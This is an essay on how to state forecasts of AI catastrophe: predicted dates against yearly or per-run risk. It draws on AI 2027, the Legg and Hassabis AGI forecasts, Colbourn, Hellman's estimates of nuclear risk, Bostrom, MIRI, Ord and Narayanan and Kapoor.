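The next update brought the dates slightly earlier again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a further update in November, after a METR report on Anthropic. Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo had spent most of 2025 moving away from 2027, the year in the forecast's title, and has now returned to it. Whether so much movement should reduce the group's credibility is a separate question,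 but the group did at least publish reasons that outsiders could check.

### Checking the forecast before the date

A dated scenario also contains predictions about the years before the main event. In April 2026 the group estimated that AI was progressing about 65 percent as fast as in AI 2027, which would put Automated Coder in 2028. Its next estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures used. The group also listed things it got wrong. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid 2026, but this had not happened, and results from the survey chosen to track public attention to AI had barely changed.

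Kokotajlo had made a dated forecast once before, in a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander thought it remarkably accurate but could point to specific errors. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

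A vague milestone makes a dated forecast hard to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance of coming true. The post credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but the post had to define the milestone more precisely before the prediction could be judged true or false. It also asks for predictions covering the years in between.

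Enough dated predictions can show which way forecasters tend to err. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd advises reading their "six months" as six to eighteen.

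### Current dates from other forecasters

On November 25, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional figure of 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his definitions from an earlier interview. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can also match exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

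Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Earlier in 2026, his estimate was three to five years, though reports differ.

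Hassabis and Legg could easily disagree by several years, even though both appear to be saying "about 2028", because Hassabis's AGI is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI. If Legg still expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, minimal AGI at the end of 2027 would mean full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, sees only about a 20 percent chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

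Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, instead gives a probability for a single year. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimates a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. This is an annual risk of the capability arriving, not of an AI using it. For people who expect AGI this soon, forecasting a date is nearly the same as giving an annual rate. Legg's forecast, for example, had only thirteen months to run when he made it.

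### What "two years" can mean

The LessWrong note *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that "two years" can mean the conditional mean as well as the median. The conditional mean is the average over only the cases where AGI eventually arrives. A commenter there usually thinks in terms of the mode, and observes that this tends to make timelines look shorter.

The mode, median and mean of a forecast can fall in different years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 25 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030. Another 25 percent is spread evenly from 2031 to 2040, and the last 10 percent is for AGI never arriving. The mode is 2028, the median is 2029 and the mean, if AGI arrives at all, falls in 2030, so the speaker could honestly give any of those years as the predicted date.

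The mode, median and conditional mean also respond differently when the forecaster changes their mind. If the same person raised the chance of "never" from 10 to 55 percent and halved all the other figures, the mode would still be 2028 and the conditional mean would still be 2030. But the forecaster would now think that AGI will probably never arrive, and would have no median date. The median is therefore the safest of the three to quote alone. The note's advice to state any sizable chance of "never" alongside it is sensible, and following it takes only a few extra words.

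### Readers who took 2027 as a prediction

Readers who mistake a scenario for a prediction are harder to deal with. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine Inc, opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted "the end of the world" for April 2027. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in only one of them, in 2030. The article then reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034, as though he had postponed the same event, when the first date was supposedly for extinction and the second was for a capability.

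The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident about 2027. It had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario, and it has since added a paragraph on that uncertainty to the foreword. Kokotajlo had also called the team "highly uncertain" when he introduced the scenario online. The group complained that several newspapers had credited Kokotajlo with a date that its website calculated from Lifland's inputs, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's by default. It accepted that people could easily make the mistake of comparing its old mode with its new medians, because it hadn't displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

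These replies are a good answer to anyone who says the group claimed certainty, but a weaker defense of the title, since the writers knew before publication that 2027 was earlier than their medians and kept it partly to avoid rewriting. Ord would rather forecasters presented a broad distribution than any single year. A smaller change would have been to add a line under the title giving Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031. This would have taken almost no effort and might have spared the group some of the headlines.

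## The case for stating the risk now

If 2027 passes without an AI catastrophe, readers who took AI 2027 as a prediction will ask why it was wrong. They would not ask this of a forecaster who had put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent a year, because that forecaster expected none in 2027. Unless something has changed, the 2 percent estimate will apply to 2028 about as well as it did to 2027.

A yearly risk describes a danger that people already face, so they can decide whether to accept it without agreeing on when disaster will come. They can also compare it with dangers they know. A 2 percent yearly risk of AI killing everyone, for example, would give every person, including children, a higher chance of dying within a year than the average 65-year-old American has.

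### Warnings that come too early

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten defends people who repeat a warning many times before it comes true. In his example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor objects because nobody knows whether that dose is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By then the patient considers the doctor a fraud. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right to object every time, because any drug is toxic at some dose and nobody knew which.

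Alexander does the arithmetic for the war in Ukraine. Some commentators had argued that Russia would never respond to Western weapons deliveries with a nuclear strike, since it hadn't responded that way to the earlier ones. Suppose an observer starts with two equally likely theories. Under one, each new type of weapon brings a 2 percent chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and under the other the chance is zero. Three new types arrive and nothing happens. This was certain under the zero-risk theory and had a probability of 0.98³, or 94.1 percent, under the other. The observer should now give the 2 percent theory a probability of

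0.941 / (0.941 + 1) = 48.5 percent

and the zero-risk theory 51.5 percent. Three warnings that seemed to fail should have moved the observer by only a point and a half.

Alexander admits to making this mistake. In 2024 he dismissed worries that President Biden had developed dementia because the same worries had seemed unfounded in 2020 and 2022. He estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4 percent chance of developing dementia each year. After two years of not following the question, he should have started from a risk of about 8 percent, whatever he thought of the people raising the alarm.

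Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AIs, argued like the patient. They said that AI safety advocates had worried about AIs trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then about 10²⁴, and both proved safe, so there was no reason to listen to them about 10²⁵. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. The dispute is therefore about the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and it is worth checking at each increase whether AI has reached it.

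This reply works better for dangerous capabilities than for catastrophes. A patient who keeps raising the dose will certainly be poisoned, but an AI able to do enormous harm might never do it if the safeguards hold. Someone who warns of a catastrophe can therefore use Alexander's arithmetic, but can't assume, as he does, that the event must happen eventually.

In the same example, a patient who has tolerated 500 mg and stays at that dose is in much less danger than one who doubles it, so most of the risk is step risk, which comes with each increase in dose. If AI risk also comes mostly from each new frontier model, a forecaster who gives a yearly figure has to guess how many there will be that year.

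Alarmists could use the same argument to excuse any number of failed warnings, and Alexander sets a limit on it. He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. They win repeatedly and democracy survives. Unlike with a rising dose, there is no reason to expect this risk to grow each time, so Penny's confidence should count against her. Suppose Penny puts the risk at 90 percent per term, while a listener thinks it is practically zero but at first considers both views equally likely to be right. The listener's combined estimate of the risk is then 45 percent. If democracy survives one Republican term, the chance that Penny is right falls from 50 to 9 percent, and after three such terms the listener's estimate of the risk is 0.09 percent. If Penny had said 2 percent, she would have lost almost no trust over those three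 terms, and it would have taken 109 to cut her chance of being right to 10 percent.

Listeners can apply this rule only if the person giving the warning states a number. The doctor in the story never does, so the patient can say the doctor was wrong three times, and the doctor can say that "might be unsafe" was true every time. A doctor who had put the risk at 2 percent would have had a good answer to the charge of fraud. If the doctor had said 90 percent, the patient would have been right to stop trusting the warnings.

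### Colbourn's 10 percent date

Greg Colbourn, who advocates a global pause in AI development, found a way of giving dates that comes close to stating the present risk. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked forecasters to put the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the headline, in place of the median. That year should also be the deadline for solving alignment. Anyone who prepares for the median date accepts a 50 percent chance of being too late, which Colbourn considered a gamble with everyone's lives. He adapted an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw a 10 percent chance that aliens would land within 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more than it was doing about AI. (In a footnote, he wondered whether people would just argue endlessly about the 10 percent.)

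The 10 percent date is more informative about the near future than the median is. The three forecasts with a five-year median put it about nine months away if the hazard is constant, seven months if it is falling, and two years and eight months if it is rising.

Colbourn's 2022 post also claimed a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. A commenter objected that his main evidence, an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, put the chance at more than 10 percent within fourteen years. Colbourn answered that this might mean 6 or 7 percent within ten years, which would hardly change what he did. Another commenter reported a figure of about 8 percent by 2032 from a 2019 survey. Colbourn's answer is reasonable, but it shows that 10 percent is a convenient round number.

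In January 2026 Colbourn updated the post as *AI Risk timelines* (2026) and announced that the 10 percent date was now that year. He took the figure from a web page that combines forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. The page gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive within a range of years beginning in 2027, and roughly a 10 percent chance that it would arrive earlier. Colbourn assigned that 10 percent to 2026. He conceded that other forecasts pointed to 2027 but said this would make the situation only slightly less urgent.

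On January 5, Colbourn gave a 10 percent chance by the end of the year. That is an annual risk of about 10 percent, so he was now stating a rate instead of a predicted date. He also changed his demand to a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, because he did not expect anyone to solve alignment in 2026.

The 10 percent, however, was the risk that AGI would arrive, and one commenter doubted that the forecasts were about AGI. Metaculus's question about "weak AGI" uses four tests, none of them dangerous: a version of the Turing test, a set of language puzzles, the SAT mathematics section, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Colbourn replied that a single system must pass all four, and that such a system would be able to do much else. The commenter answered that the rules would allow a developer to train one network on those four tasks alone. Colbourn accepted this but said nobody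 seemed to be doing it. He thought the most relevant test would be whether an AI could do AI research as well as the leading companies' staff, though by the time anyone could confirm that, it might be too late to act.

The same commenter questioned the step from AGI to catastrophe. Colbourn agreed that he had left out part of his reasoning, which was that AGI would automate AI research and the resulting superintelligence would be lethal. The commenter still saw nothing in the four tests to suggest that a system passing them could improve itself. Colbourn thought that even if the process took a couple of years, humanity would probably pass a point of no return soon after AGI.

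Colbourn's 2022 post took a better approach. He wanted forecasters to give both the 10 percent year and the probability of doom if AGI arrived in that year. He cited a survey of people working on AI risk, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI that does not do what people intend was 30 percent, though he suspected this was too low for AGI that arrives early. Multiplying 30 percent by the 10 percent for 2026 gives a 3 percent chance that AGI arrives in 2026 and leads to doom, possibly years later. "3 percent" would still have made an alarming headline, and readers could have seen which of the two numbers they disputed.

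Readers can also mistake the passing of a 10 percent date for a failed prediction. If 2026 ends without AGI and Colbourn's new 10 percent date is in 2027, many readers will think he has postponed his prediction, although his original figure implied a 90 percent chance that AGI would not arrive in 2026.

### A yearly risk of nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence has never failed, so estimating its failure rate is difficult in the same way as estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, published his first estimate of the failure rate of deterrence in 2008.

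In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman wanted to settle a disagreement between two former US defense secretaries. James Schlesinger said that the country would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara said that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". Neither gave a rate or a date. Hellman observes that the risk would be acceptable if deterrence had a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each year, but that at 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. He refuses to write of "the probability of a nuclear war" without giving a period of time, because he thinks the phrase makes no sense without one.

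Hellman's first estimate covered only one route to war, a crisis involving Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he identified three events that could have started such a crisis, including the deployment of American missiles in Turkey. Three events in fifty years is a rate of 6 percent a year. He put the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis at 33 percent, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying the three gives a yearly risk of nuclear use between 0.2 and 1 percent. Since a first use might not lead to full-scale war, Hellman put the yearly risk of full-scale war by this route lower, at 0.02 to 0.5 percent. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) calls such an estimate a lower bound because it ignores every other cause.

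Hellman now prefers a cruder method, which he set out in comments to a government-funded study, *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). He starts with rates that are obviously too high or too low and narrows the gap. He rejects 10 percent a year because the chance of surviving sixty years would have been less than 1 in 500. He rejects 0.1 percent because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years. At one major crisis every 66 years, the world would have to survive about fifteen like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in that time. This leaves roughly 1 percent a year, by which he means anything from 0.3 to 3 percent.

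Hellman also uses near misses as evidence. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge. That October, according to one crew member, a Soviet submarine captain gave orders to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it.

The Concorde shows how much near misses can reveal. Before July 2000, the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash, but its tires had failed ten to a hundred times as often as other airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. That month, a burst tire ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Hellman thinks a proper analysis of the earlier failures might well have grounded the fleet in time.

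A yearly rate can also be compared with an official standard, as Hellman does in the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks*. Under the official criterion he discusses, the risk of full-scale nuclear war would have to be about 0.0005 percent a year. He estimates the risk at 1 percent a year, which is 2,000 times as high.

### What critics made of the 1 percent

Hellman's comments went to a study that Congress had ordered, which the National Academies published as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The report concluded that there is little direct evidence of how likely nuclear war is and that the policy value of an overall risk analysis is unclear. It judged risk analysis more useful for narrower questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing picks up radiation. The report called the method of narrowing upper and lower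 bounds intuitive, but noted that the method has the usual problems of expert judgment and that nobody has tested it widely.

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* rejects numerical estimates of that risk altogether. It suggests that analysts inflated some estimates during the war in Ukraine to create urgency. Outsiders also tend to raise their estimates with every threat and miss the reasons to lower them, because threats are public while efforts to calm a crisis are often private. And no one can settle which subjective estimate is correct. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 in 100.

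The case for Hellman's lower limit is much stronger with Kennedy's estimate than with Bundy's. With Kennedy's lower figure, the chance of at least one war in fifteen such crises is 99.8 percent, so Hellman is right that 0.1 percent a year is too low. With Bundy's figure, the chance is only 14 percent, and crises of this kind would add just 0.015 percent a year. Hellman's 1 percent therefore depends heavily on how dangerous 1962 was and on how much risk comes from smaller crises and accidents.

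Hellman admits that he can't tell a risk of 1 percent a year from 2 percent. But a rough estimate may be enough when the acceptable level is thousands of times lower. Even 0.015 percent a year is thirty times the official criterion. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), he argues that stating a number forces both sides to justify their positions and to say how much risk they would accept. Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols, agrees that the danger is unacceptable but thinks numbers confuse many people and can be twisted by others.

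Hellman also defines the event loosely, using "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably although he knows that a nuclear war could stay limited. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) were stricter in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asking 110 specialists and 41 expert forecasters about a catastrophe in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Forecasters of AI risk would do well to define their event as precisely.

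### Small numbers and rising risks

A risk of 1 percent a year sounds small, so a government may decide every year that it has more urgent problems. Hellman's remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. In a published exchange of letters with the French philosopher Dupuy, he calculates that a yearly risk of 1 in 500 adds up to nearly one in six over a ninety-year life, about the same as one round of Russian roulette. At 1 percent a year, the risk over an 85-year life is 57 percent.

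The lifetime figure depends on the annual risk staying constant. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) reports that in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". It also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 percent this year and each year's risk is 80 percent of the previous year's, the total for all time is only 5 percent. Anyone who gives a lifetime figure should therefore say that it assumes no change. With that stated, the figure is useful because it shows the risk of leaving present policies in place.

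A constant number can also hide a growing danger. Hellman uses a constant rate because he can't tell when the next crisis will come, though he knows that the real risk varies enormously. By his estimate, the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, making it at least eighty times as dangerous as the average month. The Strategist adds that one year's risk can change the next year's, and argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the world had come so close to it in 1962.

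Hellman raised his own rate when circumstances changed. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he writes that the world was playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it. If the revolver has six chambers, that is a rise from about 1.2 percent a year to 17 percent. A stated risk therefore needs the date it was estimated, and the forecaster has to keep the estimate current.

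Updating the estimate is not enough if the risk rises faster than governments can respond. Alexander advises people to start with a rapidly rising graph of AI's power and interpret each warning with that graph in mind. A forecaster can similarly give the risk for several years ahead. The rising forecast with a five-year median puts the risk at 0.6 percent for the first year, 3.8 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third. A government that might wait if it heard only the first figure would also see the increase forecast for the next two years.

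## The case for leading with neither number

Anyone who forecasts AI risk several years ahead has to guess what AI companies will do in each of those years. Several writers would leave both that guess and the predicted date out of a public warning, though they disagree about superintelligence itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has good grounds for putting a number on that risk, and Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence may be worth building even if the risk is high.

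### Danger that comes with an act

Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Asteroid strikes are a state risk, one that builds up with time, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The risk of nuclear war also builds up with time, because the missiles are ready to launch every day, so Hellman's yearly rate makes sense.

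*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that total existential risk would jump when someone created the first superintelligence and then probably stop rising. By then, either a catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent future ones.

Suppose that a certain kind of training run has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe follows immediately. The annual risk then depends on how many such runs companies carry out, and when.

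| Runs with a 10 percent risk each | Risk in 2027 | Risk in 2031, if no catastrophe has happened | Risk over 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in 2027 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| One, in 2031 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| One, equally likely in any of the five years | 2% | 2.2% | 10% |
| One every year | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| Two every year | 19% | 19% | 65% |

The yearly figure ranges from zero to 19 percent across the rows, although every run is equally dangerous. When the date of the run is uncertain, the figure also depends on what the person estimating it knows. At the start of 2031, people inside the company know whether the run has taken place. Their figure for the year is zero if it has and everyone is alive, and 10 percent if it hasn't. The 2.2 percent is for outsiders who can't tell, which would include most of the public if the company kept its training runs secret.

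A warning that gives the risk per run, such as "10 percent each time", avoids all of this. That risk is also the figure a company's board needs when it decides whether to go ahead. Putting off the only run from 2027 to 2031 would make 2027 look risk-free, but the total risk over the five years would still be 10 percent unless someone used the delay to make the run safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out when the speed of progress matters. In their model, A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the speed at which it rises. If governments do nothing about the danger, the hazard is

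δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α controls how the danger changes as technology advances, and ζ controls how it changes with speed. Faster progress also means less time at each level, so the total risk of getting from one level to another varies with speed as Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each new technology carries its own risk whenever it arrives. The economist Charles Jones made this last assumption in his "Russian roulette" model of technology.

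Under Jones's assumption, doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time it lasts. Someone who followed only the yearly figure would think the world had become twice as dangerous, though the chance of surviving that stretch of progress would be unchanged.

If all the risk comes from developing new technology, the safest course is to stop developing it. But if existing technology is dangerous too, stopping makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the same hazard continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above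 zero and could easily be high. This conclusion is about technology as a whole, and they accept that holding back one especially dangerous technology might work better than changing the speed of everything.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the distinction to argue for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who faces a small risk of death every day without surgery and a large one during it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

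He then lets the launch become safer over time. Suppose, for illustration, that its risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Once the risk reaches 20 percent, waiting another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, or by one part in forty. It would also expose each person to a roughly one-in-forty chance of dying before the launch, so waiting no longer helps. This calculation produces a launch date without using a yearly risk of AI catastrophe. But it counts only people alive today, and concern for future generations could justify a much longer wait.

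A figure for each launch or training run still leaves out the state risk from models already in use. Gan counts that risk as well, and slower development prolongs it.

### A warning with an "if" in it

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state their warning in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the formula that turns an arrival date into a risk of catastrophe, they put q, the probability that the AI leads to catastrophe, close to 1, but they give no distribution for when the AI arrives.

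Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they give no date on their book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they, too, can warn of the danger from AI but not say when it will arrive. They also list forecasts that went wrong. In 2021 the Metaculus community expected general AI in 2049, but its forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and AIs reached that standard in July 2025.

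MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives examples of technology arriving both sooner and later than predicted. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped build a working airplane two years later. (The book's website gives his prediction as a thousand years.) For the past fifty years, people have predicted that fusion power was twenty years away. These examples are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but they don't count against a forecast with a wide enough range.

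A year without disaster can't discredit a warning that covers only what happens if superintelligence arrives. But nobody can check the warning before superintelligence arrives, and by then it would be too late. The warning alone also gives a government no reason to act this year instead of in 2050. Yudkowsky and Soares base their urgency on a separate claim, that AI might come soon and that nobody may be sure of it until it is too late for an international response.

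MIRI's researchers would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. If "surprised" means a chance below 10 percent, their guess implies an average annual risk of arrival of at least about 11 percent for two decades. Kokotajlo's forecast implies about the same annual risk until January 2029.

Yudkowsky disliked the title *AI 2027*. In an online discussion, he said it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, at the expense of more cooperative people. He has long told others to stop trading "their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs", and complains that they now trade made-up figures for p(doom). Kokotajlo replied that his group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky had kept quiet because he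 expected to be ignored, and he conceded that his silence might have been a mistake. Kokotajlo now thinks *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title.

Another participant doubted that Yudkowsky had avoided dates himself. Yudkowsky had made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that runs to 2030, and had once suggested that young children might not live to reach kindergarten. The critic took these as hints that he expected AI capable of destroying humanity by about 2030. The critic argued that if such AI comes after 2037, the hints will look worse than the explicit forecasts of 2050 that Yudkowsky ridicules. A published distribution would have protected him from this by showing readers how much probability he gave to later years.

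Bostrom objects to the condition in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, since 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. On his figures, even a 90 percent chance of doom would not be enough to rule out a launch, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to be very sure of their prediction, and they probably are.

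### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord is willing to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, but he objects to summing up his forecast as a single year. In his essay for Forethought, he loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years.

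Ord gives so wide a range partly because well-informed people still disagree about the date. Anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that people whose estimates fall outside it see things less clearly, when they may well be right. Many of the experts also have wide ranges. Kokotajlo, whom people think of as expecting AGI very soon, has an 80 percent range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

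A minister might use this uncertainty to justify choosing the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting for AI experts to agree on a date is no better, because they probably won't agree until the AI has almost arrived.

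Ord thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone warrants, because they will be least ready for it. He also thinks some people should work on projects that take a decade, such as founding a research field or rising through the ranks of government. He points out that by 2035 the US will have had at least one more president, China may lead in chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept, so plans tailored to today's world could be useless. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of coming within that time, so the book keeps most of its expected value.

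One commenter agreed with Ord about the distribution but still thought most people should concentrate on early dates. The commenter put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. The commenter also thought an early arrival would be more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less would have changed. Work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates transfers less well.

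The forecasts explain only a small part of this disagreement. If a five-year project is worthless once the AI arrives, it keeps 80 percent of its value on Ord's odds and 50 percent on the commenter's (leaving aside that they are forecasting different milestones). Ord thinks some long projects would have ten or a hundred times the impact of quicker ones, which would easily outweigh that difference. Agreeing on the date would not settle the disagreement, because the two also differ on how much good the long projects do.

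Wide ranges are hard to explain to people who don't think in distributions. A reader asked Ord what to tell friends who want to know when the AI apocalypse is coming. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The reader thought this might work on policymakers, but less well on friends.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, would like people to talk about dates much less. She thinks the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that people should now be working on solutions. Her solution is an indefinite pause in the development of frontier models until it is safe to continue. She argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking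 for something faster, which turned out to be worse. They treat the median date as a deadline after which nothing counts, and forget that AGI has an even chance of coming later. She also finds that dates make people panic and quibble about the forecast.

Someone who replied to Elmore agreed that people plan too much around one median year, but pointed out that most officials have not yet accepted that very powerful AI may come within the decade. Forecasts based on data had already helped get governments' attention. Elmore expects people in power to listen once the public does.

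Her argument works best for people who already want a pause. Anyone still deciding needs some idea of the timing, because a pause that began thirty years too early would give up thirty years of better AI while preventing very little harm.

### Numbers too weak for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who were at Princeton when they wrote AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments basing policy on such probabilities. They don't object to existential-risk forecasting as academic work, and they largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities for unique events. But they argue that a state that limits people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing their models openly, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. If that justification is a probability,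 the forecaster has to be able to explain where it came from.

Insurers can explain their estimates of a driver's risk by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

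A good theory can help estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's agriculture. AI forecasters have nothing comparable, though some estimate the computing power that AGI needs by comparison with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the asteroid models, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

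That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except when it is below 1 percent, in which case they say 1 percent. For a 95 percent chance that the better forecaster gets the better score, you would need to score about a hundred million forecasts from each with a logarithmic rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

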